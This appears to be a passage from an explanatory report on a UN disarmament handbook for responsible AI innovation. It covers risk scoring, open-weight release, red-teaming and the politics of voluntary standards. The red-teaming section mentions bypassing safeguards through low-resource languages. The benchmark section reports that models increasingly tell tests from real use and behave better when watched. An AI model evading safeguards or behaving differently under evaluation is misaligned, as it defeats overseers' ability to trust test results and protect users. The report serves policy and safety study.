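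The boundaries between the bands are also unclear. In the key to Righetti and Boulanin's matrix, 6 belongs to both the medium and the high band. A score of 3 is low in the key but medium in the matrix itself. The student could therefore treat a risk scored 6 as medium, which she should reduce, or as high, which she should reduce drastically or avoid altogether. Because she wants to publish, she has a reason to prefer the milder reading.

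The scores also leave out what other people have released. If equally good voice-cloning programs are already free online, fraudsters can use those, so her restrictions may prevent very little fraud but would still make the model harder for some patients to get. The table is useful as a record of her assumptions, which a colleague can dispute, but she should not decide by the scores alone.

### Whether to publish the code and weights

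Publishing the weights is the hardest part of the decision because it is practically irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, warns that nobody can contain such a model after its release and that others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. A developer can start with restricted access and widen it later, but can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. This is a good argument for caution at the start, though not for keeping every model closed.

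The case for openness is also strong. Righetti and Boulanin argue that open papers and software let researchers check one another's results and work faster, and give the latest knowledge to people who could not otherwise get it. They wrote in IEEE Spectrum in June 2025 that losing such resources would be devastating to robotics.

But open resources also help armed forces and violent groups. Righetti and Boulanin cite Betaflight, an open-source program for flying drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers use in drones that explode on their targets. The US and Chinese militaries have reportedly used Llama, a family of models that Meta released for download. The Islamic State group used open-source software along with commercial drones. Righetti and Boulanin add that military use is not necessarily misuse. These examples are therefore clearer evidence that makers lose control over who uses their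 work than that openness has done more harm than good.

Restricting access to AI can also create risks between states. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues discuss whether developers should make the data and algorithms behind the most advanced systems openly available, and cite Segun's *The global security risks of open-source AI models* (2025), a post on UNODA's blog. They find it plausible that open access could help more countries and violent groups develop military AI. They also find it plausible that restricting access could increase resentment among countries that lack the technology and lead some of them to respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons.

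Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a matter of degree and oppose restricting access indiscriminately. A developer can release parts of a system in stages and watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or give access only to trusted researchers who accept terms of use. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends tiered release.

These compromises also have drawbacks. Righetti and Boulanin worry that laboratories, companies or governments could use access checks as a pretext for closing off research, and they want clear rules to prevent this. Licences that forbid harmful uses give a developer grounds to sue violators or cut off their access, but will do little to stop an anonymous fraudster. Identity checks may exclude researchers who lack the backing of a well-known university, which could worsen inequality between countries.

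The choice of what to withhold also matters. An attacker who has the weights can use a model almost at once, while one who has only the code must still find data and train the model. That is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but a much smaller one for a small voice model that a student could train on a university's computers. If she kept the weights private but published the full training code and data, she might delay a capable attacker only briefly.

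### What benchmarks and red-teaming can find

Much of the method depends on knowing what a system can do, and developers mostly find this out through benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To test whether a model could help with weapons, experts write questions that range from undergraduate knowledge to specialised material, and a second AI program can mark the answers. This makes models easy to compare, but Boulanin and colleagues note that the result depends on the quality of the questions and does not really show how deep the model's knowledge is. A model may also score well because the questions and answers were in its training data.

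Red-teamers instead try different approaches and adapt them to the model's answers. They can find weaknesses that nobody had written a question about, and they can repeat an attack later to see whether a safeguard now stops it. But the work is slow, and the results depend on who does it. The experts who red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI varied in creativity, motivation and ability. A team that works only in English may also miss weaknesses in other languages. Researchers have shown that attackers can get around safety features by making requests in languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

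OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows how far actual misuse can differ from what developers expect. Its testers focused on malicious software and misleading political content. After release, OpenAI also found people using the models to write spam for a dubious medical product and to act out racist fantasies. The testers' concerns were reasonable, but they could only look for misuse they had thought of. Righetti and Boulanin's advice to release work in stages addresses this problem because the first users reveal some of what the testers missed while the developer can still change course.

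Even when a test is accurate, someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has acknowledged that it is hard to decide when a model "significantly" improves a person's ability to make a biological weapon.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that tests can overstate or understate the danger an AI model poses. AI models had done well on written biology tests by mid-2025, yet they gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A benchmark score can therefore exaggerate how much practical help a beginner would get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a model may behave better in a test than it does afterwards.

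The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that outsiders can still find weaknesses in a model after its release. Anthropic could withdraw the model, and the student could do the same with a voice model hosted on her university's server. But she could not withdraw weights that strangers had already downloaded, so a few colleagues testing the model and finding no problems would be a weak reason to publish the weights.

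## Publication, use and criticism, July 2025 to December 2026

UNODA was promoting the handbook's approach three weeks before the handbook came out. On 10 July 2025 Ovink, Palayer and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network spoke in Geneva at AI for Good, an annual summit organised by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. According to UNODA, more than 200 people heard them argue that change has to start with educating AI practitioners. Manlai had also helped with the project, and Boulanin and colleagues thank her in the 2025 SIPRI report.

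UNODA announced the handbook on 5 August and presented its message to two specialist audiences that autumn. On 27 September Ovink joined a panel at the Conference on Robot Learning in Seoul, in a session on foundation models for robotics, which are large AI models that can control many kinds of robot. Google DeepMind and Seoul National University hosted the session. On 13 October he met researchers at Princeton University's programme on Science and Global Security. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025) describes the handbook as part of this outreach but gives no attendance figures. The Seoul session was probably more useful, because it reached engineers who build civilian robots. The Princeton programme has worked on arms control for decades, and its members need little persuading that technology can threaten peace.

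The handbook is available only in English, as a free PDF and a paperback. UNODA's website has menus in all six official UN languages, but the handbook's French page offers only the English file. A lecturer who teaches in Arabic or Portuguese would have to translate the exercises first. The paperback is unlikely to reach many students, since a Swedish bookseller lists it at 389 kronor.

### The end of the EU-funded project

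The EU's funding was due to end in December 2025. On 17 October UNODA asked for three more months without more money, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026. UNODA had found it hard to make the activities diverse enough, partly because participants from the Global South had increasing difficulty getting visas. It planned to use the extra time to hold an event in the Global South to share the material and train people who work on civilian AI and policy. This would have partly corrected the project's European slant, since four of the workshops in UNODA's log were in Europe and one was in New York. There appears to be no public record that the event took place.

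The project also appears to have ended without a successor. The *Annex to the 2025 Annual Progress Report* of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, lists two other projects on emerging technologies. In one, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research monitors scientific developments that matter for disarmament. In the other, UNODA helps states protect civilians from conventional and emerging weapons. Neither is meant to train civilian AI practitioners. The list covers only decisions in force in 2025, so it would not include a renewal agreed later. But in June 2026 UNODA's project page still described a three-year initiative and mentioned no next phase.

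If nobody is responsible for updating the handbook, parts of it will go out of date quickly. It came out before Anthropic reported the extortion campaign that used Claude Code, and almost a year before the US government used export controls against the company's newest models. Its risk assessment method should stay useful longer than its examples and its account of the law.

### Evidence of use

By December 2026 there appeared to be no independent review of the handbook, no published syllabus that assigned it and no public download figure. The notices about it come from UNODA, SIPRI and booksellers, which all have a reason to promote it.

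Righetti and Boulanin's paper on open robotics cites the project's teaching material. Boulanin co-wrote the handbook, Righetti sat on the project's advisory board, and both acknowledge support from the same EU decision. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues also cite the handbook and recommend their own classroom activities to professors. These citations show that people involved in the project continued to use its work, but they don't show that anyone else has adopted it.

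Some use has probably gone unrecorded. Lecturers can give students a free PDF without telling anyone, many universities keep their syllabuses off the public web, and a mention in a UN document would be easy to miss. Seventeen months is also a short time for a teaching text, since universities often plan courses a year ahead. The lack of recorded use is therefore weak evidence that the handbook has failed. The audience of 200 in Geneva is also weak evidence of success, because people can attend a talk without changing a course or a research plan.

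### What the authors found about their audience

More is known about the handbook's intended readers. In the 2025 SIPRI report, Boulanin and colleagues describe how far companies and universities already practise responsible innovation. They rely heavily on their own workshops, roundtables and interviews, so they heard mostly from people willing to discuss the subject. They were also assessing the need for an approach they had spent three years promoting. Their findings are most convincing where people admitted weaknesses, since a company has little to gain from saying that it neglects the risk of misuse.

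Large companies do the most to counter misuse. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics told the authors that their safeguards had allowed them to detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. Most major AI companies have also published a safety framework or similar document describing the risks of their models and how the company responds. But these documents contain few technical details about, for example, how a company tests whether its model could help somebody make a chemical weapon. In a closed meeting, company representatives said that such details could help attackers get around the safeguards, and that they preferred to share them with other companies and government agencies. This is a good reason to keep some methods secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how well the safeguards work.

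Small and medium-sized firms often said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. These firms make up the largest share of Europe's AI industry and typically have few or no staff to look for possible misuse. At an online roundtable, they asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. The handbook comes close to meeting this request, because its brief included sample tools and risk templates, but it is mainly for students and teachers.

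Universities seldom teach the subject. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft University of Technology, Umeå University and Tallinn University of Technology as exceptions. Three of the four helped host the project's meetings, so the list may partly reflect whom the authors knew. Elsewhere, lecturers may have crowded timetables or a curriculum set by the government. Academics also advance their careers more by publishing than by being cautious. Many large universities have a review board that can advise on misuse, but researchers, especially junior ones, reportedly often release work without consulting it, sometimes even when they are required to.

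Righetti and Boulanin add that students may see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering, so they suggest teaching responsible innovation within robotics courses. The handbook's short exercises would suit such courses, since a lecturer can fit one into an ordinary technical class. Righetti and Boulanin also want the profession to encourage risk assessment, limit the spread of high-risk material and agree on red lines.

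Boulanin and colleagues also found that most of the supporting material from civil society was in English, and that it rarely connected AI with international peace except when discussing weapons. The handbook helps to fill the gap in material on AI and peace beyond weapons, but so far it has done nothing about the shortage of material in other languages.

### The objection to voluntary practice

The handbook creates no obligations, and careful work takes time and money. Suppose two companies are about to release similar voice-cloning programs, and a proper check for misuse takes two months. If both check, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other can win customers in the meantime and fraudsters get a cloning program anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to skip the check whatever the other does, even if both would prefer everyone to do it. A doctoral student who holds back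 code while a rival publishes has a similar problem.

Boulanin and colleagues largely accept this objection. They call responsible innovation a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would benefit if all took care but each has an incentive not to. They cite reports that ChatGPT's release led Google and Anthropic to bring out their own models sooner. Many people who worked on safety at OpenAI left afterwards because they disagreed with the company about how carefully it was assessing risks. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want governments to coordinate minimum standards for everyone.

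The objection is weaker against the less demanding parts of the handbook's method. Asking a colleague how an attacker might use a program takes an afternoon, and a company that keeps fraudsters off its service may also avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Competition matters most for measures that delay or prevent a release.

The authors' reply has a weakness of its own, which shows in their recommendations.

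| Addressed to | Main recommendations in the 2025 SIPRI report |
|---|---|
| Academics | Set an example, discuss misuse in technical classes, reward caution through peer review and promotion, work with other disciplines |
| Companies | Explain how they assess risks, let vetted outsiders test models without safety restrictions, share methods with smaller firms |
| Governments | Encourage universities to teach the subject, build up independent testing, give small firms guidance |
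| International organisations | Inform governments about the risks, coordinate their own work, help countries pool resources for testing |

The handbook gives states a role in setting standards, but none of its specific recommendations to governments is a minimum standard. A government could follow all of them without requiring companies to test anything. The handbook also points out that governments can begin without agreeing on international rules. This makes the advice easier to follow, but a company could still skip the two-month check.

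UNODA and SIPRI had reasons to keep the Handbook's proposals modest. In roundtables and public statements, the largest AI companies favoured light national regulation and doubted that a UN body could respond quickly enough. Practitioners from countries without a major AI industry were more supportive of international rules, partly because they saw no other way to correct harms that fall mainly on poorer countries. Meanwhile, the US government had revoked an executive order that encouraged companies to work with it on preventing misuse. A proposal for binding global standards would have had little chance of adoption in late 2025, but that doesn't make voluntary measures sufficient.

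### Rules and promises in 2026

Events in 2026 gave the objection some support. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's critics cite its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Such commitments are especially vulnerable to competition, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, the decision shows that others cannot rely much on a promise that a company is free to withdraw.

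The US export-control order in June applied only to Anthropic, so it was no substitute for common rules. The minimum standards that Boulanin and colleagues have in mind would apply to every developer, and developers would know in advance what to do.

UNIDIR chose a voluntary approach for military AI. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), put online on 29 January, is a practical guideline for companies. A company that makes AI for an army already knows that its work has a military use, whereas the handbook is meant for people who may never have considered the possibility. The framework was still being developed after the February summit on military AI in A Coruña, when UNIDIR (2026) was looking for collaborators and assured them that taking part involved no binding commitments. This probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but they can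 still ignore the guideline if they expect to gain by doing so.

Involving companies in writing the rules also risks a form of regulatory capture in which companies gain undue influence over policies, norms and standards. Two SIPRI researchers, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, discuss this risk in an essay of 26 November, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). Governments want companies to take part in talks on military AI because companies often develop and maintain the technology, but they insist that the decisions belong to states alone. Blanchard and Bruun respond that a government can have formal control over a decision without making it independently. To decide independently, they argue, it must also know enough to set the terms on which companies take part and to judge what companies tell it. The question will soon matter in practice,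 because a General Assembly committee voted on 30 October to hold talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

The same argument applies to minimum standards for civilian AI, since the largest companies have much of the expertise in testing advanced models. Boulanin and colleagues describe a dispute in the EU over whether to legally require companies to assess how their models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Companies lobbied against legal requirements, and the member states settled on a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This is evidence of lobbying but not necessarily of capture, since another reported reason for the choice was that methods for evaluating risks were too immature to make compulsory.

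A government without its own experts would struggle to tell whether the methods were immature or companies just wanted to avoid the cost. Boulanin and colleagues recommend independent testing partly to keep corporate interests from steering AI policy. Such testing would not oblige companies to do anything, but governments probably need it to write a minimum standard without depending on the companies that would have to follow it.
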